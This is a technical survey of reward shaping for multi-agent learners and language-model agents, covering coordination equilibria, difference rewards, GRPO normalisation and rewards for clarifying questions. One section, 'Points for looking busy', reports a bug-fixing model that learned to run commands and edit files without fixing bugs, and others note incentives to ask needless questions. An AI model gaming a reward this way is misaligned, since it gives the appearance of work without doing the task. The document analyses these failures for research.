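Suppose the locked door opens only while the helper stands on a button. An episode has two steps. In the first, the learner goes to the door or stays away, and at the same moment the helper goes to the button or stays away. In the second, if both are in place, the learner walks through and the team receives 1. Each move into position costs the team 0.1. With γ = 0.9, both agents receive these returns:

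| | Helper goes to the button | Helper stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Learner goes to the door | −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Learner stays away | −0.1 | 0 |

If both agents go, they are in equilibrium, because either one would reduce the return from 0.7 to −0.1 by staying away. They are also in equilibrium if both stay away, because either one would reduce the return from 0 to −0.1 by going alone. Without the penalty for moving, both staying away would still be an equilibrium, and it would be the flat point described earlier.

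Suppose we add a potential that is 0 at the start and the end, 0.3 when one agent is in place, and 0.7 when both are. If one agent goes alone, the team receives shaping rewards of 0.27 and then −0.3, which add up to 0 after discounting. If both go, the rewards are 0.63 and then −0.7, which also add up to 0 after discounting. Every entry in the table stays the same, so mutual inaction remains an equilibrium.

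Shaping does give the agents more chances to meet. Suppose the learner uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5, all its estimates start at 0, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. Without shaping, one visit to the door without the helper lowers its estimate for going to −0.05, and it doesn't go again. With shaping, its estimate after each lone visit is 0.085, 0.060, 0.014 and −0.026, so it goes four times before it stops. If the helper happens to try the button in 20% of episodes, the chance that they meet during these visits rises from 20% to 59%. When they meet, both steps give a positive total reward (0.43 and 0.3), so going looks better to both agents at once.

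If they don't meet, the learner goes back to staying away.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Devlin and Kudenko also showed that a shaped Q-learner learning alongside other agents still behaves exactly like an unshaped one with higher or lower starting Q-values. Starting values affect only how long learning takes for a single Q-learner that keeps exploring, but with several learners they can also affect which policies the agents learn, because each agent's early choices determine what the others experience.

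Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with two Q-learners in a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe option with a reward of 9 and a risky one. If it takes the risk, both agents then choose between the same two actions. The reward is 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. Taking the risk and matching is the best equilibrium, but taking the safe option is also an equilibrium.

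| Extra reward | Result over 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | Best equilibrium in 72% of runs, safe option in the rest |
| Potential that favours matching | Best equilibrium in 100% |
| Potential that favours a mismatch | Safe option in 100% |
| Bonuses that aren't potential-based | Agents learn to mismatch |

Agents given the misleading potential settled on the safe option after about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle, so faster convergence did not mean a better result. The potential probably made the risky option look bad, because the agents kept mismatching there until the first agent stopped taking the risk. They did not settle on mismatching, since that isn't an equilibrium.

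The bonuses in the last row were 10 for taking the risk and 30 for a mismatch. A mismatch was then worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, while a match was worth only 20, so the bonuses created a new equilibrium.

A bad potential slows a single learner down, but it can lead a team to settle on a worse outcome, even though the theorem still holds.

### A helper with its own goals

So far both agents have received the same reward. Suppose instead that only the learner benefits from getting through the door, and each agent pays for its own move. The first number in each cell is the learner's return and the second is the helper's:

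| | Helper goes to the button | Helper stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Learner goes to the door | 0.8, −0.1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Learner stays away | 0, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

The helper now does better by staying away no matter what the learner does, so the only equilibrium is for neither agent to act. No choice of potential for either agent can change that. Shaping might bring the helper to the button a few times early in training, but the helper would learn to stop going.

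The designer has to change the helper's task reward. If the helper receives a share w of the learner's reward, going to the button is worth 0.9w − 0.1 when the learner is at the door, so the helper gains by helping once w exceeds about 0.11. Both agents doing nothing is still an equilibrium after this change, and shaping can then help them find the better equilibrium.

Helping can also be worthwhile when agents meet repeatedly, if a helper that refuses gets no help later. Devlin and Kudenko cite an experiment by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other in any single round. An agent with shaped rewards led one without them to joint behaviour that earned a higher average reward.

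### Agents that hold doors open for each other

The experiment closest to the help game is by Yalcinkaya and colleagues. Agents open doors for each other by standing on buttons, and the team gets a reward only after every agent has reached the tokens in its task.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues used two layouts with two agents and two with four agents. They drew new tasks for every episode and always gave at least one agent a real task. In about half of the two-agent episodes, the other agent had no task and could only help. All agents shared one policy network, which they trained for 10 million steps with independent PPO. In this form of PPO, each agent learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment.

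The full method had three parts. At each step, the agents saw what remained of every task, so they didn't need to remember their progress. A network trained in advance turned each task into a list of numbers that the policy could use. Potential-based shaping assigned each agent a potential of 1 if its own task was complete and 0 otherwise.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained every combination of elements with five random seeds to measure what each element contributed. No combination without shaping escaped poor solutions, but shaping wasn't enough by itself. In the two-agent layouts, agents that had to remember their own progress never succeeded in more than half of episodes, with or without shaping.

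The table gives success rates for shaped agents that could see the remaining tasks. Each rate is an average over five seeds, with 1,000 test episodes per seed. The larger tasks had up to 10 stages, compared with at most 5 in training.

| Layout | Task network trained in advance | Task network trained with the policy | Trained in advance, larger tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons, two agents | 82.1% | 85.9% | 52.2% |
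| Rooms, two agents | 86.6% | 87.0% | 55.9% |
| Buttons, four agents | 73.6% | 56.8% | 35.5% |
| Rooms, four agents | 79.5% | 60.0% | 39.2% |

Training the task network in advance made little difference with two agents but a large difference with four. The agents' value estimates also helped decide who should do which task. Choosing the assignment with the highest total estimate raised success from 79.5% to 83.0% in the four-agent rooms, where agents start near different tokens. This made little difference in the button layouts, where the agents' positions are nearly symmetrical.

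Besides opening a shortcut for a teammate, the agents learned to hold doors for each other. In one episode, both needed tokens in the same locked room. One waited at the door while the other pressed the button, and then they moved forward together, keeping the door open instead of entering in turns. These are individual examples, and Yalcinkaya and colleagues didn't count how often the agents behaved this way.

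#### What each agent maximises

Yalcinkaya and colleagues cite the 2011 theorem as proof that their shaping doesn't change which team behaviour is best. But their episodes end, and the published formula has no exception for the last step. An agent that has completed its task therefore still has a potential of 1 when the episode ends, which breaks the rule that the terminal potential must be zero. The released code may handle this differently.

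If the program follows the formula, the return of an agent that starts with an unfinished task is

γ^(N−1) · S + γ^N · D

where N is the number of steps in the episode, S is 1 if the whole team succeeds, and D is 1 if this agent's own task is complete at the end. The second term is a lasting personal bonus. The experiments used γ = 0.99. With the 100-step limit from an example in PyPI's *dfa-gym*, the package that contains the button-and-door games, the possible returns include:

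| Outcome | Team reward alone | With the lasting bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents finish at step 40 | 0.676 | 1.345 |
| Only this agent finishes, and time runs out | 0 | 0.366 |
| Neither finishes | 0 | 0 |

Helping is still better when it is certain to work, since 1.345 is well above 0.366. A solo finish would be worth more only if it ended the episode about 70 steps sooner than the joint success.

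Helping can stop being optimal when it puts the agent's own task at risk. Suppose a joint plan lets both agents finish at step 40 with probability p and otherwise leaves both tasks unfinished. Under the team's reward, the plan is worth trying whenever p is above 0. With the lasting bonus, its value is 1.345p, so an agent that could safely finish alone should help only if p is above about 0.27. Early in training, when partners are unreliable, p could easily be lower.

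For an agent with no task, the bonus strengthens the incentive to help. Its potential is 1 throughout, so it loses 0.01 at every step. The discounted total is 0.182 if the episode ends at step 20 and 0.634 if it lasts 100 steps. Opening a door for its teammate can therefore reduce the agent's losses by ending the episode sooner, in addition to earning the team's reward.

Setting the potential to 0 at the end of the episode would restore the guarantee but remove some of the guidance. The agent that finishes last would get no shaping reward for finishing, because completing its task ends the episode. A potential that rises with each completed stage would still guide that agent earlier in its task. Yalcinkaya and colleagues didn't compare these versions, so part of the large benefit they found may come from the personal bonus rather than from potential-based shaping. The bonus doesn't directly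 raise the success rates, which count only episodes in which every task was completed.

### Giving each agent credit for its part

A *difference reward* makes credit assignment easier by paying each agent for its own contribution:

difference reward = team's result − result the team would have had without this agent's action

In the help game with a shared reward, suppose "without" means the agent stays away. If both agents go, the helper's difference reward is 0.7 − (−0.1) = 0.8. If it goes alone, it gets −0.1 − 0 = −0.1, and if it stays away, it gets 0. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on what the helper does, so its actions rank in the same order, with the same gaps in reward, as under the team's reward. Both agents staying away is therefore still an equilibrium.

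Difference rewards reduce the noise in the helper's reward. Suppose a second pair of agents elsewhere in the building also earns the team a reward of 1 in half of all episodes. The team's reward then varies for reasons unrelated to the helper, but the helper's difference reward does not. The method needs a simulator or a learned model to estimate what would have happened without the helper. It also adds little when success is all or nothing. If the team succeeds only when every task is complete, removing any agent that has a task reduces the result to 0, so each of those agents gets the full team reward.

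Designers can also give advice to a whole team. Xiao and colleagues extended shaping advice from single learners to teams by letting each agent's potential depend on the agents' observations and actions. Such a potential can express a rule like "stay on the button while your partner is in the doorway". Because the potential depends on actions, it needs the same correction as look-ahead advice.

#### Who receives the bonus

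Most extra rewards in team tasks are plain bonuses for useful events. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) shows that who receives the bonus can decide whether the agents cooperate at all. In one task, a layout of the cooking game Overcooked, a counter separates two chefs, and one has to pass ingredients across for the other to put in the pot. The game's built-in reward gives 3 to the chef who places an ingredient in the pot, but the chef who supplied it gets nothing until a soup is delivered.

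The agents didn't learn to cooperate with this allocation, but they did when Urgun and Gungor split the same bonuses equally between the chefs. The team's total reward for each event was the same in both versions, so the allocation matters only if each agent learns from its own reward, as it did here, rather than from the team total.

A potential based on the contents of the pot would avoid this problem if both chefs used it, since both would receive the same shaping reward whenever an ingredient went in. But a potential can also pull a team apart. In another of their tasks, two agents must stand next to an item of food together to collect it, and the hand-written reward was based on each agent's distance to the nearest food. Suppose there are three items:

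| Food | Learner's distance | Helper's distance | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Rewarding each agent for approaching its nearest food draws the learner to A and the helper to B, where neither can collect anything alone. For each food item, Urgun and Gungor took the distance from the agent farther away, and they measured progress by the smallest of these distances. Here that is the distance to C, which both agents can reach in five steps. They used this measure to diagnose faulty rewards, but its negative would be a natural potential for any goal that needs two agents in one place.

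### Rewards that programs write or learn

Urgun and Gungor mainly wanted a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to repair such rewards. They fixed a set of measurements for each task before the search began. In Overcooked, their program replayed recorded situations and checked whether a reward favoured useful actions, such as starting a complete recipe, over useless ones. In the food-collecting task, it measured how the reward divided credit. The language model used the results to revise the reward program, but the final choice depended only on the task reward.

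In all three tasks, the repaired rewards led to a higher task return than any other design tested, including rewards from the same model with the same tools but no measurements. Reassigning the credit for placing ingredients within a repaired reward almost eliminated cooperation. The repaired rewards don't have to be potential-based, so nothing guarantees that they keep the original equilibria, but selecting them by task return is a practical safeguard in the environments tested.

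In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) had agents learn the extra reward from experience. Their program ranks past episodes by the sparse task reward and trains a network to give higher total reward to the better episodes. The agents then train on the network's reward and produce new episodes, and the cycle repeats. This improved learning, especially with more agents and sparser rewards, in a grid world where several agents had to find their way while seeing only what was near them.

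They also proved that, in an environment without chance, a learned reward preserves the Nash equilibria if it ranks every pair of episodes exactly as the task reward does. Both conditions are demanding. If the task rewards only success, all failures are tied, so the learned reward must give them all the same total. Before its first success, a learner needs a network that scores promising failures above others, but such a network doesn't meet the ranking condition.

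When outcomes depend on chance, a ranking of them isn't always enough to choose the best action, because it doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another. In the locked room with a back exit, failing is worth 0, going alone 0.656 and getting help promptly 0.81. If help comes half the time and the learner otherwise fails, asking is worth 0.405, so going alone is better. A learned reward of 0, 1 and 10 for the same three outcomes keeps their order but makes asking worth 5 and going alone worth 1, so the learner would choose to ask.

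Abboud and Gal also found that learning the reward and the policies together can fail. When the agents explored too little, they fell into repetitive movements. The network then learned its reward from those episodes, and the new reward reinforced the movements. More exploration reduced the problem.

#### Can each agent learn its own shaping reward?

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) tested agents that each learned a separate shaping reward from local observations. Three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Agents with learned shaping scored −24.20 on average, no better than the −23.19 of independent agents without it (p = 0.421). Agents trained with a shared critic that saw the whole environment scored 1.92. Akella concludes that close coordination requires centralised training.

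The evidence is too thin for such a general conclusion. It comes from one environment with three agents and three random seeds, and the learned rewards weren't potential-based. The scores are also hard to interpret. The task reward consists only of penalties for distance and collisions, so it can't be positive. A score of 1.92 must therefore include some of the hand-written bonuses that all the agents received. The agents with the shared critic covered only 0.27 landmarks on average, compared with 0.89 for those with learned shaping and 0.96 for the independent ones. Akella attributes this to a conflict between local and team goals, but the bonuses in the score make it impossible to tell which team did the task best.

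The button-and-door agents learned to coordinate without a shared critic, but they had advantages that Akella's agents lacked. They shared one policy network, saw the whole game and every task, and received a potential that a designer had written.

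## Step rewards and asking for help in language-model agents

Shaping also applies to language models that fix software, search for information or use other tools. The state is the text so far: the instructions, the model's output and its tools' results. An action adds text, from a single token to a whole step such as a command or a question to the user. When the model finishes, a checker gives a task reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. There is usually no discounting (γ = 1), so the shaping reward is the change in potential.

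The natural potential is the agent's chance of success given the text so far. Suppose an agent starts with a 0.2 chance of fixing a bug. Finding the right file raises the chance to 0.4, and asking the user about an unclear requirement raises it to 0.7, so these steps earn shaping rewards of 0.2 and 0.3. The last step earns −0.7, whether or not the fix succeeds, so the shaping rewards add up to −0.2, which is the negative of the starting text's potential.

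### A test for step rewards

A language-model agent's text only grows, so the agent can never return to an earlier state. Any step reward that depends only on the text can therefore be written as a change in potential. For example, if the agent receives 0.1 for every file it edits, the potential of each text is the total of these rewards so far. The potential has to return to 0 at the end, however, and such rewards usually lack the final deduction that this requires.

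A designer can therefore test a step reward by adding it up over whole attempts. The best policy stays the same if every attempt at the same task gets the same total, but a total that depends on what the agent does gives the agent a new objective.

### Paying a tool call for changing the answer

Nobody knows an agent's exact chance of success midway through a task, but a program can make the agent answer early and check the result. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. The program collects one answer just before the code runs and another after the model has seen the output and reasoned about it. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. The reward for the tool call is the second score minus the first, which is 2 when a wrong answer becomes right and −2 when a right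 answer becomes wrong.

The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, against 63.7% for the best earlier agent of the same kind. It was also faster on a visual-search test, taking 2.3 seconds per question where the earlier agent took 3.6. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of the difference, the average on five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%. Under the sum, the model could raise both scores by writing its answer down early, but subtraction cancels that gain. This comparison doesn't measure how much the difference adds to a reward for the final answer alone, because Feng and colleagues compared those two only on training curves, where TACO finished higher.

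The paper describes the step reward as a change in potential, where the potential is the correctness of the early answer, but calls this "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". Invariance is not guaranteed because the step reward favours being wrong at first. A model that is right both before and after the tool call earns 0 for the call, while one that is wrong before and right after earns 2, even though both give the correct final answer. An exact potential-based reward would also reward the reasoning before the call for the answer it reaches, and would subtract the last score at the end.

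The program also ignores the tool reward whenever it is negative, leaving only the final-answer reward to discourage misleading calls, so gains and losses don't balance. The harm is limited because each attempt earns at most one tool reward, however many calls it makes, and that reward has a weight of only 0.15, compared with 1 for the final answer. Weights from 0.05 to 0.5 all gave averages between 67.7% and 68.1%.

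### Paying for proof steps that a checker accepts

Mathematics allows stricter checks on individual steps. Lean is a program that verifies proofs written as a series of commands called tactics, and it reports where a proof first goes wrong. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned these reports into step rewards. Every tactic in a complete proof gets a reward of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05 and all later ones get −0.1, since nothing after an error can make the proof valid.

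The program subtracts the group's success rate from each of these rewards and applies the result to the first token of the tactic. If one attempt in four succeeds, its tactics get 0.75, while tactics in the failed attempts get −0.30 before an error and −0.35 from the error onwards. If all four fail, the final result produces no update, but the tactics still get −0.05 before an error and −0.1 from the error onwards. The model then becomes less likely to repeat any of these tactics, with a smaller reduction for those that Lean accepted.

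The table gives the share of problems that one model, STP-Lean, solved within 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains competition problems and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

| Reward used in training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Final result only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic rewards only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

Tactic rewards helped only when combined with a reward for the final result, and only on MiniF2F, though with 32 attempts the combination also beat the final-result reward alone on ProofNet, by 18.6% to 17.4%. A second model gained 0.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet within 64 attempts. These gains are modest given standard deviations of up to 0.8 points.

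Kim and Yun present the chance of completing the proof as the ideal potential and claim no formal guarantee for their own scores. Lean may accept a step that brings the proof no closer to completion. In one failed attempt at an Olympiad problem, the model made nine valid substitutions of pairs of small numbers into an equation, then called a tactic that could not handle what remained. The nine substitutions got the milder penalty, although a potential based on the chance of success would hardly have changed.

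We can write the step rewards of any single proof attempt as potential differences by setting the potential to 0 at the end and working backwards. But two attempts at the same theorem can require different potentials for the theorem statement, so no single potential function fits both. A complete proof with five tactics earns 5, which gives the statement a potential of −5. A failed proof with three valid tactics and two later ones earns −0.35, which gives the same statement a potential of 0.35.

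Kim and Yun also tested crediting each tactic with its own reward plus all later rewards, which is closer to what the shaping theorem assumes. This version solved 57.5% of MiniF2F, compared with 59.2% when each tactic received only its own reward.

### Where group-normalised training breaks the guarantee

The shaping theorem applies to a learner that maximises its total reward. GRPO and its variants first convert rewards into advantages, which can break the theorem's guarantee even when the step rewards have the exact potential form.

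Subtracting the group's average does no harm, because it lowers every attempt's reward by the same amount. Crediting each step only with its own reward can break the guarantee, because a gain on one step is no longer offset by a matching loss on another. Adding up the rewards over the whole attempt first keeps the guarantee but, as described earlier, gives the agent no guidance.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes a separate problem, the one behind the collapse of Wang's household agents: when every attempt fails, even a tiny step reward takes over. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the designer has multiplied the step rewards by a small weight λ. If x is a step's reward before weighting, x̄ the group's average and σ its standard deviation, the advantage is

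λ(x − x̄) / (λσ) = (x − x̄) / σ

The reward weight cancels out, so Wang measured largest advantages of about 7 to 9 whether the weight was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. Training without the groups in which every attempt failed recovered only part of the lost performance.

There are good reasons to divide when the reward is only pass or fail. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge and Liang, 2026) proves that under mild conditions the division speeds up convergence by adapting the update size to each prompt. The division improved results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no clear difference at 7 billion. It also affects how much each prompt counts. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives a weight of √(P/(1 − P)) for a prompt with success rate P, which is 3 at 90% and 0.33 at 10%. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) treats the division as optional and notes that some implementations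 omit it.

A designer who wants to keep the division can apply it to the task reward and the step reward separately and multiply by the weight afterwards, as TACO does, so that the division doesn't cancel the weight. The weight needs to clearly favour the final result, because Verma found that giving every part of a reward equal variance made correct answers count for too little.

### Points for looking busy

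A step reward can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. In the same account, Verma describes training a model with 14 billion parameters to fix bugs in software repositories. When the only reward was for passing tests, the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens within roughly 30 updates. Over five further versions, Verma stabilized training and added points for actions such as running commands and changing files.

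As Verma intended, the points kept attempts in a group from all scoring zero, which gave training a gradient to follow. But the model learned to run more commands and make more edits without fixing more bugs. After 146 updates the average reward was 0.181, slightly below the 0.196 at update 16, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test.

Taking back the points at the end would have removed the incentive to look busy, but it would not have produced working fixes. Verma also blames the small training set (about 280 bugs) and a model too weak to fix such bugs often enough to learn from success. No run used points more closely tied to fixing the bug, so the account doesn't show which of these causes mattered most.

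Verma's remedy is to give extra rewards mainly when the task succeeds. With a plain sum of rewards, an earlier search agent had used sources better and reduced its costs, but its answers got worse. Tying the extra rewards to correctness fixed this. However, a strict version gives no reward before the first success. Verma therefore keeps some rewards active throughout, such as those for valid commands and for progress that a program can verify, like a form field that contains the correct value.

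Giving extra rewards only on success still doesn't guarantee the best policy. Suppose success earns 1 and the extra rewards can add up to 0.5. A method that succeeds 60% of the time and earns the full extra reward with each success averages a reward of 0.9. One that succeeds 80% of the time without extra rewards averages 0.8, so the agent will learn the less reliable method.

### Training agents to ask people

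A question to the user resembles the crate robot's call, except that the user usually answers. The harder part for a language model is noticing that it needs help. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. Each task contains several *blockers*, gaps that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. About 42% of the blockers are missing facts, such as the time limit in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions.

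Most blockers become apparent only after the agent starts work. On the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it saw only the task description. The agent can ask questions of a simulated person, a language model that checks each question against the list of blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the simulated person returns the missing information. Otherwise, it replies that the question is irrelevant.

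The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines *precision*, the share of questions that hit a blocker, with *recall*, the share of blockers the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the SQL tasks within three attempts when it was given all the missing information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for it. In software engineering, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. GPT-5.5 later had the best overall result of the ten models tested, solving 29% of all tasks with an Ask-F1 of 53%, though stronger models have come out since.

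#### A reward for each good question

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 tasks from one domain at a time. The model earned 0.3 for each question that identified a new blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of each task, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of blockers it had found. The reward did not depend on solving the task.

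Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all improved on 30 held-out tasks per domain. Training on SQL also improved help-seeking in software engineering, and training on software engineering improved it in SQL, though by less than training in the same domain. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of noticing what it can't resolve. Transfer in both directions supports this, but a single held-out task changes the share solved by 3.3 percentage points, and both domains use the same question tool and the same kinds of blocker. They report no run with a reward for solving the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewarding questions worked better.

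On a task with four blockers, an agent that asks four good questions earns a total of 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2, even if it then writes no code, while an agent that solves the task by a lucky guess earns 0. The penalty for repeated questions does prevent the endless asking that a plain bonus encouraged in the locked-door example.

The reward also sets an implicit price on a person's time. If a question has a chance q of hitting a new blocker, it is worth

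0.3q − 0.1(1 − q) + q/4

which is positive when q is above about 0.15. The agent should therefore ask whenever it has more than a 15% chance of hitting a blocker, however little the answer would help it solve the task. Below that level it does better by staying silent, so a model that starts out asking poor questions could learn to stop asking. Trinh and colleagues pay the final share only to agents that found at least one blocker, in order to discourage silence. But the share is 0 for a silent agent anyway, so this condition has no effect.

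#### Judging the wording of a question

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) rewarded clarifying questions in dialogues about bookings, such as restaurant reservations. One part of the reward is for using the required format, and the other is for the quality of the question, which a second language model scores on properties such as relevance and clarity. Again, there is no reward for completing the task. They trained on synthetic dialogues with deliberate ambiguities.

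On MultiWOZ, a standard set of such dialogues, task success rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.0's 44.1%. This is good evidence that better questions can lead to more completed tasks. But the total reward again depends on asking, because the format part gives full marks only if the output contains a clarifying question. An agent that correctly goes ahead without one earns less. Still, conversations did not get longer, which suggests that the trained model didn't ask too much in this test.

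#### Rewarding what a question rules out

A question can sound good and still yield nothing new, so in *ECHO*, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) measured what the answer contributed. In their main game, the agent must identify a secret number by asking about its properties, such as whether it is even. The reward for each question is mainly the fraction of the remaining candidates that it eliminates, with small terms for matters like variety and a bonus for finishing efficiently. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters learned to solve the game about as reliably as leading models. It also learned faster than with a single reward for the whole attempt, and asked fewer questions that eliminated nothing.

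Adding up these fractions creates a bias toward asking more questions. An agent that narrows 100 candidates to 10 and then to 1 earns 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. One that goes from 100 to 50, 25, 5 and 1 earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, although it needed twice as many questions. Setting the potential to −log₂ of the number of candidates removes the bias, because the rewards on both routes then add up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6, which is the information gained in bits. To keep the guarantee, the final potential must be set to 0 even if an attempt ends with five candidates left, which adds log₂ 5, or about 2.3, to the reward for the last step.

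ECHO instead avoids the bias by not adding up the fractions. It compares each question only with questions asked at the same turn in other attempts, so eliminating 90 candidates always scores higher than eliminating 50. However, a question gets no credit for making a later one more useful. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact once attempts diverge, because the agents then have different information.

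| Step reward | What a step earns | Separate reward for task success? | Why the totals differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | Change in the correctness of an early answer | Yes | Only the tool call earns a difference, and nothing repays it |
| Lean tactics | 1, −0.05 or −0.1 | Yes | Depends on the result and the number of tactics |
| HiL-Bench | 0.3 or −0.1 per question, plus the share of blockers found | No | Useful questions are extra income |
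| SpeakRL | Format and judged quality of the question | No | Asking is extra income |
| ECHO | Mainly the fraction of candidates eliminated | Bonus for finishing | Depends on how the agent divides up the search |

### Guiding an agent towards questions, or paying for them

Rewarding good questions changes the objective, and sometimes the designer should want that. Trinh and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks give the same score to an agent that checked what the user meant and one that guessed correctly. The agent that guessed may be wrong next time, and the tests may not cover everything the user cares about. If users want a say in such decisions, asking is part of the task and belongs in the task reward. A direct reward for questions also has a practical advantage, because it can distinguish between failed attempts, whereas shaping rewards from exact potentials cancel when GRPO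 adds up the rewards in each attempt.

HiL-Bench and SpeakRL both found that task success rose even though it was not rewarded. However, HiL-Bench includes only tasks that reference models solve at most 5% of the time without asking for help, so its results provide little evidence about tasks that an agent could complete alone, such as the locked room with a back exit.

If only success and the user's time matter, rewarding an agent for asking questions leads it to ask unnecessary ones, as the bonus for requests did in that room. Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and the designer can include a penalty for interrupting the user in the task reward.

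For a task with four blockers, the designer could set a task reward of 1 for passing, a penalty of 0.05 per question and a potential of 0.2 for each blocker found. Each question that finds a blocker then earns a net 0.15 immediately, and 0.2 is subtracted at the last step for each blocker found.

| Attempt | Total with potentials | Total with the HiL-Bench reward |
|---|---|---|
| Four good questions, task solved | 0.8 | 2.2 |
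| Four good questions, task failed | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| No questions, task failed | 0 | 0 |

With the potentials, an agent that can't use the answers will eventually stop asking. That is right if the questions only waste the user's time, but wrong if the designer wants the agent to report gaps it can't resolve. The potentials also need a training method that learns from individual steps, such as one with a critic.

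Both approaches require the designer to assign a value to the user's attention, which is hard to do. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, instead limit how often the agent fails to ask when help would improve the result. If help would improve the result in 20 of 100 tasks and the designer tolerates a 10% miss rate, the agent may fail to ask in two of those 20. Within that limit, it should ask as rarely as possible. They prove that the best rule is to ask whenever the chance that help would improve the result exceeds some threshold.

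The method works during use, on top of an already trained agent. It estimates the chance that help would matter and asks when the estimate passes a threshold, which it adjusts as results come in. It also asks occasionally when the estimate is low, because otherwise it could not detect cases where help would have mattered. In medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics, it asked for help far less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did when deciding for itself, without missing useful help more often.
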